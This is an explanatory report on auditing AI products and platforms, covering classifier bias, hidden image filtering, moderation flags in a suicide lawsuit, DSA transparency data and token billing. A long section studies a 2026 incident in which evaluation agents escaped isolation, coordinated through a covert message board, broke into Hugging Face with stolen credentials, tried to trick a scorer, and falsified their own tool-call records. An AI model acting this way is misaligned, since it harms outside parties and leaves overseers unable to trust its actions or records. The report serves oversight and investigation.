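| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
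| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more hatred when the writer only implied it. Google's classifier missed little of the hatred in Civil Comments because it flagged most of what it received. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which its developer, Jigsaw, published, but much worse on SBIC. A provider's results on its own data may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on other text.

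The researchers balanced each collection between hateful and harmless examples, whereas most real traffic is harmless. If Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments held for the million messages above, its classifier would raise about 75,800 flags, of which 1.2% would be correct. Ordinary harmless messages are probably less likely to be flagged by mistake than the test examples, so the true share of correct flags would be higher. Still, a respectable test result doesn't mean that most flags in use are correct.

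Some of the errors came from thresholds. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implied hate speech, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its scores separated the two groups much better than its flags did. Perspective would score a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, and a lower threshold would have caught far more of the hateful statements. An auditor who received only the flags would have concluded that Perspective couldn't recognise this kind of hatred.

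Hartmann and colleagues tested for bias directly by swapping a word for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding dominant group, keeping the rest of the sentence the same, and comparing the scores. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service and sample. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24, which would push a sentence scoring 0.3 over a flagging threshold of 0.5. Words for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white".

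The services over-flagged speech about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hatred. In one set of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's classifier flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The services more often missed hatred towards disabled, Asian and Latino people, and implied hatred towards LGBTQIA+ people. An auditor who used flag counts to compare how these communities behave online would mostly be measuring how the classifiers respond to particular words.

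The labels in the test collections contain mistakes too. Two of the researchers read 1,086 of the supposed misses and decided that 7% to 12% weren't hateful, depending on the service. They were unsure about another 12% to 18%. These disagreements are too few to explain the largest gaps in the table, but they make small differences between services meaningless. The results also describe old models, and OpenAI evaluated its current moderation model for release weeks after the last experiment.

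### Filtering that leaves no flag

So far, a classifier's objection has produced a flag or a refusal. In DALL·E 3, it could instead produce a different picture. OpenAI had found that innocent prompts sometimes led an early version to draw suggestive images, particularly of women. One such prompt described someone enjoying a picnic in the park. The company therefore added a correction that worked as follows:

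1. DALL·E 3 generated a picture from the prompt.
2. An image classifier checked the picture for sexual content.
3. If the classifier objected, the system sent the same prompt to DALL·E 3 again with a special setting switched on.
4. With this setting, the classifier steered the image model away from suggestive content while it drew the new picture.

The rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts meant to provoke them. This is good for users, but the system card does not mention telling them that an earlier picture existed. Because the prompt stayed the same, the revised-prompt field would not have shown the correction either.

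An auditor who measured how often DALL·E 3 sexualised women would have got an accurate result for the product but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the image model. The model might still have tended to sexualise women, with the classifier keeping those images from users. In that case, if the provider later removed the classifier to save time, the images would reappear without any change to the model.

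DALL·E 3 could also correct images that were already acceptable. On the benchmark that OpenAI used to track false alarms, the final classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable images, down from 22.3% for the first version. The system card doesn't give the rate in ordinary use. If it was close to 10%, DALL·E 3 redrew many acceptable images, and users couldn't tell which ones.

### Flags as evidence in Raine v. OpenAI

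Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) uses moderation flags to argue that the company detected his crisis and failed to act. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

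The Raines attribute these figures to what "OpenAI's own systems recorded", but the paragraphs that present them cite no log and describe no method. The complaint doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the figures come from records that ChatGPT's filters made during the conversations or from a later analysis. The family found Adam's chats on his devices, so someone could have run the text through the public moderation endpoint after his death.

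If the filters raised the flags at the time, OpenAI held hundreds of warnings about one teenager. If someone produced the flags later, they show that OpenAI offered a tool that could detect the danger. That is also serious, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had run the tool on these messages or what it had recorded. OpenAI could settle this by producing the original records, with the model version and threshold for each flag.

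Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less, so the classifier flagged many messages without rating self-harm content as more likely than not. The complaint doesn't specify how many of the flagged messages were Adam's and how many were ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's flagged messages could have included appeals to get help as well as dangerous advice, since OpenAI acknowledges that a safety-minded reply can trigger a flag. The weekly rise partly reflects heavier use. The Raines allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so the share of messages with flags may have grown much less than the count.

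Most of the flags may still have been correct. Only 8.3% were correct in the earlier example because harmful messages were very rare, but in these conversations they were common. If a fifth of the messages had concerned self-harm, about 96% of the same classifier's flags would have been correct. The complaint also quotes messages in which Adam plainly stated that he intended to kill himself. Those quotations are better evidence of what ChatGPT had received than any score.

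According to the complaint, OpenAI's Moderation API gave the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed a noose, a 0% score for self-harm. OpenAI's current guide lists self-harm among the categories that work for images. If the version that produced the score also supported it, an unsupported category is unlikely to explain the result. A classifier that scores one image at a time also doesn't take into account the months of conversation before it. The Raines cite OpenAI documentation for a claim that the API detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but a classifier can reach that accuracy and still miss many self-harm messages if most of the test messages are harmless.

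OpenAI denies responsibility. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that its lawyers told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that they argued his full chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which required parental permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

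In its public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively in the original complaint but doesn't address the flag counts. OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal and reported in December 2025 that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

The 100 referrals and the 377 flags don't contradict each other, and some messages may be in both counts. A reply could contain both a helpline referral and harmful information, and the Raines allege that this sometimes happened. Judging whether ChatGPT responded well requires reading the messages in order, including those that no classifier flagged, because neither count measures the quality of its replies.

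### Checking a company's record of its own decisions

A court can order a company to produce its records, but most auditors have to work with what companies report about themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act has created an unusually large test of such reports for social media. It requires large platforms to send an entry for each moderation decision to a public database and to publish periodic transparency reports with overall figures, so researchers can compare the two.

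*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covers all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The researchers checked the entries against the platforms' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. For example, X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but their database entries described decisions that were not fully automated. An outsider would therefore have reached different conclusions about whether a person had reviewed a removal, depending on which source they used.

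The EU then required common templates for the reports from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, repeated the comparison with 630 million entries from the second half of that year. All eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some had used different procedures for the database and the reports. Facebook and Instagram submitted nothing for two days at the end of July and caught up on 1 August, so someone who downloaded the data in between might have thought they had stopped moderating.

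Trujillo and colleagues also checked the reports against figures that the platforms didn't supply. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands. The country has about 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists a month, which makes 28.5 million possible users even on a generous count. Google suggested that privacy limits on tracking people across devices could cause overcounting, although the figure covered signed-in users. If a researcher divided removals by users, a total that large would make YouTube's moderation look lighter than it was.

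The population check is stronger than the comparison between the database and the reports, because the platform writes both and could make the same mistake in each. Trujillo and colleagues cite a proposal to also compare both with the platforms' internal data, which outsiders don't have. Each database entry contains only details about the decision, with no link to the post or account, so a researcher can show that a platform described its removals in two incompatible ways but can't look up a removed post to judge whether it broke the rules.

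## Transcripts supplied to outside investigators: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers examined more than a thousand of OpenAI's internal records after its models had broken into another company's systems.

The break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use tools to work on a task by themselves, and meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. Some agents, often ones with tasks that turned out to be impossible, began leaving messages for each other in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used Artifactory this way. Agents also reached the internet, found exposed login credentials, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company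 that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 took part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

### The terms of the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, though the original plan was two days. The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

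The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. On those subjects the public has mainly OpenAI's account. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI discloses that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. That advice falls within the agreed dates, but the investigators could not examine it because none of the seven questions covered the company's response.

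The investigators also could not run the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments such as giving the model the same tasks without a message board to see whether it would still look for a way into Hugging Face.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. A paraphrase has some of the same problems as a reasoning summary, although the investigators wrote it rather than the provider. A statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted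 nothing important to the conclusions.

The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which passages would have been blunter without that worry.

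### How the selection changed

The investigators' main evidence was a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and a set of transcripts that OpenAI supplied in stages. Each transcript recorded one agent's run, including its raw reasoning, tool calls and results.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Signs of intrusion | Unknown |
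| 5–6 August | About 285 | Signs of intrusion | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The earlier set plus 1,196 found by a search for the message board, with some overlap | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

For the first set, OpenAI searched for what it called "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the flaws the agents had used. A set chosen this way is useful for reconstructing a known attack, but it is a poor guide to how common the attack was because the selection favours agents that took part. The search could also miss agents that had used a method OpenAI hadn't discovered, since their transcripts might have contained none of the search terms.

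OpenAI used a much simpler rule for the second selection. It searched ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location and the two letters with which agents began their messages. This search also found agents that had used the board without attacking anyone, so the investigators could estimate what share joined the attack, which they could not have done from transcripts picked for signs of intrusion. They estimated that about 700 of 1,200 agents joined. The share was over 90% among the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack.

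Because the rule is simple, an outsider can also work out that it would miss an agent that communicated only through some other channel. The total of about 1,300 implies that the second search did not find roughly 100 of the original 285 transcripts. Some may have come from other dates, but others may have belonged to agents that took part in the attack without using the main board.

The investigators had proposed a broader dataset on 3 August, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting the data would take substantial time. It reconsidered after the investigators tested how much was missing. They took 15 random messages about the Hugging Face attack and could find the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. With so few messages, the true coverage could have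 been anywhere from a small fraction to about two-thirds, so OpenAI repeated the test on around 300 messages and traced 25%. Allowing for failed searches, it estimated coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back to study a fuller dataset.

The third visit changed the findings considerably. The investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They had previously thought it was a stage of some large project. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts. They found this partly because they had more data and partly because they followed up an earlier search that had missed it.

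### Tracing messages back to agents

To estimate the coverage of the final set, the investigators worked in the opposite direction from OpenAI's search:

1. They drew 100 random messages, excluding files, from those that agents had posted on the board between 7 and 13 July.
2. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact action that had posted each message, and tried other methods if the first search failed.
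3. If it couldn't find the action, it looked for other evidence of the author, such as a name or a matching topic.

The search found the exact action for 93 messages, a likely author for six more, and no author for one. Some of the six came from periods missing from a transcript because the agent's working environment had reset, and others came after the transcript broke off. The published breakdown lists seven messages with only a likely author, for a total of 101, so one probably appears twice.

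Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The figures differ because some of the agents' transcripts were incomplete. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 86% to 97%. The interval for the first starts just below 95%, so the sample alone doesn't quite justify "well over".

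These are shares of messages rather than agents. If 100 agents had posted one message each, their posts would have made up less than 0.2% of the board's messages, and a random sample of 100 messages would have missed all of them about 85% of the time. The simple search rule is better than sampling at finding such agents, because even a single post should leave the board's location in a transcript.

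The sampling also can't detect agents that never used this board. Agents communicated through other parts of Artifactory, external file-sharing services and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen, but did not check it carefully.

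Even with a larger sample, the test could not have ruled out deliberate deletion, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. If someone had deleted an agent from both, every remaining message could still have matched. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The test is still good evidence against accidental gaps, which were the problem with the first set.

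### Putting the events in order

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing power. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and assigned evenly spaced times to the steps in between.

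Suppose an agent checked the clock at 14:00 and again ten steps later at 14:10. The method would put the third step at 14:03. But if the first step had been a nine-minute download, the third step would have finished just after 14:09.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because clock readings tend to cluster and a hidden one usually had others close by. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

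This is accurate enough to show that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first. One apparent case of transcript tampering was dated before the message board was founded, and the investigators think the timing or the classification was wrong.

### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at an average of one million, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years to finish the set. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the incident were based on.

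OpenAI first had to switch off the safety classifiers that filter this model's work on hacking, because they were interfering with the analysis. It also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The AI readers searched the whole set for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

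The investigators caught several errors by AI readers. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, but the AI reader that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the write-up, it suggested that the write-up had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

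Nobody caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues doubt they would have noticed a lie. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also reports their warning that depending on AI could weaken the investigation. A model from another company would at least have had no part in the incident, although it could have misread the transcripts in similar ways.

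The findings depend on these AI readers to different degrees. Anyone with the data can check whether a quoted message exists. Counts of vague behaviours are much less certain. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches that included other kinds of tampering gave about 50%. Claims that something almost never happened are the most vulnerable to error, because an AI reader may have missed it. One search returned ten cases of agents considering whether to alert a human. Between three and six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted one.

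### Tool calls the agents falsified

The investigators found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set. These transcripts showed a command or result that did not match what actually happened. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST".

The agents altered their records to try to fool an automated scorer. They had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any ExploitGym task, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for obtaining it improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but human investigators later relied on the altered records.

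The transcripts may have kept their integrity. Agents repeatedly tried to edit or delete earlier entries, but the investigators found no case in the transcripts where they had succeeded by 13 July. The falsified tool calls were a failure of authenticity, because the entries were already wrong when the system recorded them. Companies often protect logs by storing a digital fingerprint of each entry, which reveals later changes but does not detect entries that were false when recorded.

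An auditor who can't rule out that an agent tampered with the logging software needs a second record from somewhere the agent did not control. Such a record exists for part of the Hugging Face case. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system during its investigation. The match between the two companies' records is stronger evidence of who carried out the attack than a transcript alone.

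The raw reasoning also helped. The agents made little effort to disguise it, and they often celebrated in it when a falsified result worked. The transcripts showed the preparations too. An auditor with only a list of commands and results might have mistaken "SPOOFTEST" for a glitch, and would probably have overlooked a more plausible false result.

All the falsified calls that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators can't rule out subtler ones, but they argue that they would have expected to see some intermediate cases if agents had moved on to large-scale concealment. This argument is reasonable but has a limit, because the AI readers that would have had to find the intermediate cases missed some of the simple ones, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

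OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster running Artifactory and could probably have changed old messages. The investigators had no transcripts from the days after 13 July. They think the agents are unlikely to have altered messages, since they had little reason to do it and had failed in earlier attempts, but they can't rule it out.

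A LessWrong post whose title begins *The agents used better integrity primitives than their* collects several of these weaknesses. The comparison has some basis, because 19 agents began publishing keys for digital signatures on 13 July. These signatures let other agents check who had written a message and whether anyone had changed it. But the agents signed only about 430 messages that day, so the signatures protect very little of the board's history, and they don't show whether a message is true.

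### Independence and what the access made possible

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislation should require this after serious incidents if companies won't agree to it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation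 "terrifying".

The investigators think the exercise set an excellent precedent. They credit OpenAI with answering questions openly, sharing more data when asked and bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that no rule had required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

The access produced findings that OpenAI had reason to dislike, and at least one that differs from the company's emphasis. The introduction to OpenAI's report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This claim about motive would be shaky if it rested on reasoning text alone, but the agents also already had a way to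 calculate the answers, so they had little need to steal them.

*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, called OpenAI's report disappointing because it mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found the investigators' account far more revealing. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not resolve differences between the two. For instance, they describe an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14 credentials for that day. Both may be right if the counts cover different things.

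The restrictions therefore limited what the investigators could ask more than they undermined the findings. The right to redact is still a weakness, because readers have to trust the investigators' assurance that nothing important is missing, but the larger omissions came from the agreement itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The July agreement allowed neither, and later agreements for embedded assessors have their own limits.

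The agreed scope also excluded whether agents had used the message board to attack targets unrelated to Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a website or online service, according to a journalist's post reproduced in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI found these cases through a broader review of training and evaluation. Even with every ExploitGym transcript from their week in July, the investigators could still have missed cases that happened in other runs.

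## Missing, selected and misreported artifacts, and how to test for them

OpenAI's first transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' messages about the Hugging Face attack. The investigators could discover this because they were able to compare the transcripts with the message board. Most external auditors have only what the provider returns, with no second record of the same stage. An artifact may be missing, exist only for some requests or users, or be wrong.

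### An empty field at xAI

Around March 2026, the API for xAI's image generator stopped returning the revised prompts that Urman and colleagues had planned to study. The API still had a field for them, but it now contained an empty string.

The change was easy to miss. xAI's *Release Notes* for March 2026 list additions such as speech generation and batch processing of images, but do not mention revised prompts. By November, xAI's guide to image generation listed details such as the moderation result and the name of the model used, but not a revised prompt. A program written in February to save the field would have kept running without an error. Someone who opened the file later could easily have taken the empty strings to mean that xAI had not revised those prompts.

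When an artifact disappears for everyone, the auditor can't mistake a biased sample for a complete one. But the auditor can no longer answer the question about the prompt rewriter, because only the finished images remain. Auditors can best guard against this by saving artifacts while providers still return them, and by sending a few fixed requests every week to check which fields still contain data.

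### Half of Facebook's American users

Artifacts that exist for some users and not others are more dangerous, because the auditor still gets a result. In the best-known example, Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how people interacted with links on its site, through a research consortium called Social Science One. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the academics had used the data for two years before they learned that it covered only about half of Facebook's US users, because Facebook had left out everyone whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Engadget reported that the company blamed a "technical error" and told researchers that the data for other countries was accurate.

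The remaining figures looked plausible, so the dataset gave little sign that anyone was missing. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem because the figures did not match Facebook's separate Widely Viewed Content Report, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021).

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) had published a study of the dataset a few weeks before Facebook announced the error. When they reran it on the corrected data, their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. If the omitted users had made half of all the clicks, only about 4% of their clicks would have gone to fake news, since the average of 10% and 4% is 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some reason to think it was an accident.

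The dataset's documented rule excluding links with fewer than 100 public shares distorted the estimate more than the error did. People who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links, so the rule left fake news overrepresented. In a representative sample from the measurement company Nielsen, fake news made up only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. Fixing the error moved the estimate by three percentage points, and the sharing rule apparently accounts for most of the remaining 4.5-point gap. Unlike the error, the rule was known to researchers, so they could allow for it.

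AI products also select records. For example, blocked requests left gaps in the revised prompts from DALL·E 3. For prompts about politics, Urman and colleagues recorded refusal rates of 72% for mainland China and 50% for Russia, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking countries. They could therefore read revised prompts about Chinese politics only when the requests had passed the filters.

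Retrying can make this worse. The researchers resubmitted refused requests several times, and a rewriter can produce a new text on each attempt. The version that passed the filter may have been the blandest, so an auditor could wrongly attribute its caution to the rewriter instead of the filter.

### How far missing records can move a result

An auditor who knows how many records are missing can calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose the auditor of the news product sends 1,000 requests and checks the reasoning summaries for signs that the model favoured one publisher. The product returns 900 summaries, and 45 of them (5%) show such signs. The rate over all 1,000 requests depends on the 100 that returned no summary. It is 4.5% (45 in 1,000) if none of those requests involved favouritism, and 14.5% (145 in 1,000) if all of them did.

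In general, if *n* is the number of requests, *m* the number with no record and *x* the number of records that show the behaviour, then

$$\frac{x}{n} \;\le\; \text{rate over all requests} \;\le\; \frac{x+m}{n}$$

The width of this range equals the share of records that are missing. Sending 100,000 requests instead of 1,000 would reduce the effect of chance, but the range would still be ten percentage points wide if a tenth of the summaries failed to arrive. The developer who got no summary from o3 more than 90% of the time would have learned almost nothing from this kind of audit. If 1,000 requests produced 100 summaries, five of which showed favouritism, the rate could be anything from 0.5% to 90.5%.

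Missing summaries also make products harder to compare. Suppose a rival product also returns 900 summaries, and 72 of them (8%) show favouritism, compared with 5% for the first product. The auditor still can't tell which product favours publishers more often, because the rival's range of 7.2% to 17.2% overlaps the first product's range.

The extremes are unlikely, and an auditor may have grounds for a narrower range. If favouritism were at most twice as common in requests with blank summaries as in the others, the upper limit would fall from 14.5% to 5.5%. That assumption would be hard to defend here, because OpenAI linked o3's missing summaries to tool calls, and a news product would mostly favour a publisher when it searched. The auditor could start by checking whether the requests with blank summaries involved more searches than the others.

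### Correcting for an imperfect record

The range above treats the 900 summaries as accurate. If summaries often drop the passage that the auditor is looking for, even the upper limit may be too low. Two figures describe how well a record captures a behaviour. Sensitivity is the share of true cases in which the record shows it, and specificity is the share of other cases in which the record correctly doesn't. The observed rate combines the true cases that the record catches with the false ones it adds, as in the earlier equation for admissions in reasoning summaries. Solving that equation for the true rate gives

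$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the observed rate of favouritism in summaries is 5%, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the specificity is 1, meaning that summaries never show favouritism that is absent from the raw trace. The true rate is 0.05 divided by 0.4, or 12.5%. Of every 1,000 raw traces, 125 contain favouritism, and the summariser keeps it in 50 of them.

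The answer is very sensitive to the two inputs. Every row of this table starts from the same observed rate of 5%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 25.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 7.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0% |

In the last row, the summaries report the behaviour in 5% of traces that lack it, which accounts for the entire rate the auditor observed. If the specificity were any lower, the formula would give a negative rate, which would suggest that an input is wrong or that the result is partly due to chance.

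The auditor can combine the correction with the range for missing records. If 12.5% of the 900 requests with summaries involved favouritism, that is about 113 requests. Counting between none and all of the 100 requests with blank summaries as favouritism too gives an overall rate of 11.3% to 21.3%, which is above the 5% the auditor first calculated.

The auditor can't estimate the sensitivity from summaries alone, because the auditor can't see the cases they left out. Suppose the provider opens 200 raw traces that the auditor has picked at random. Of these, 25 contain the behaviour, and ten of those 25 have summaries that show it. The estimated sensitivity is 0.4, but with only 25 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.61, which puts the true rate between about 8% and 24%. The auditor could also read the rate for this batch directly from the raw traces. The sensitivity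 is more useful for later batches that come without raw traces, as long as the provider hasn't changed the summariser. The auditor has to pick the sample, because a provider could choose traces that its summariser had handled well.

### Token counts

An auditor can compare a reasoning summary with the answer, but the customer never receives the text needed to check a billed count of reasoning tokens. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that for every answer token, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini generated about 25 reasoning tokens, o1 about 39 and o3-mini about 46. Even at 25 to one, the customer sees only about 4% of the billed output tokens.

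Sun and colleagues describe two ways a provider could exploit this. It could charge for more tokens, model calls or tool calls than the work required, or quietly substitute a cheaper model or tool for the one it had sold. They argue from incentives and do not accuse any particular company. Some evidence comes from gateways, which resell access to other companies' models. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found undisclosed model substitution at gateways and billing deviations of up to 62.8%.

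xAI has included the exact cost of each request in its API responses since April 2026. Customers can use this figure to check the company's arithmetic, but not the token count that goes into it. Arithmetic is still worth checking. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, report that a single test run of o3 used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. That is about $600 per million tokens, while the price table in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* gives $40 for o3, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

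CoIn, short for "Counting the Invisible", is a system for auditing the count itself. It requires a third party that both the provider and the customer trust, and it works as follows:

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It converts each token and each block into an embedding, using a model that the auditor has chosen.
2. It joins each token's embedding to that of its block to make a fingerprint, then computes a hash of every fingerprint. A hash is a short code that changes if the input changes at all.
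3. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The provider gives the final code, the root, to the auditor.
4. If a customer questions a bill, the auditor requests the fingerprints of some randomly chosen tokens, along with the neighbouring codes needed to recompute the root.
5. Two small classifiers judge whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

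For a trace of 4,096 tokens, 12 neighbouring codes are enough to connect any token to the root, because each level of the tree has half as many codes as the one below. If the recomputed root matches, the fingerprint was part of what the provider committed to. But every code would still match if the provider had padded the trace with filler before building the tree, which the classifiers are meant to detect.

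The paper's headline detection rate of 94.7% is for cases where fabricated tokens outnumbered genuine ones three to one, so the provider billed for four times the model's actual reasoning. When only 10% of the tokens were fabricated, CoIn caught 40.1% of cases. A customer could compensate by auditing several bills. At that rate, five audits would produce at least one alarm about 92% of the time if they were independent.

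CoIn would also flag some honest providers. Its classifier that compares blocks with answers rejected 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes steps that contribute nothing to the answer. CoIn samples more blocks after a failure, which reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. To clear itself, a flagged provider would have to show the customer the original reasoning.

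CoIn requires a great deal of cooperation from the provider, which has to build a tree for every response it might need to defend, answer the auditor's requests, and reveal embeddings for up to about 40% of the blocks. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on CoIn, concede in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* that hashes offer little assurance when the provider runs the whole process.

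Their alternative, PALACE, estimates how long the hidden reasoning should have been. The auditor trains a small language model on examples that include a question, the full reasoning and the answer. The model then predicts the number of reasoning tokens from a customer's question and answer. PALACE flags the provider's count if it is too far from the prediction.

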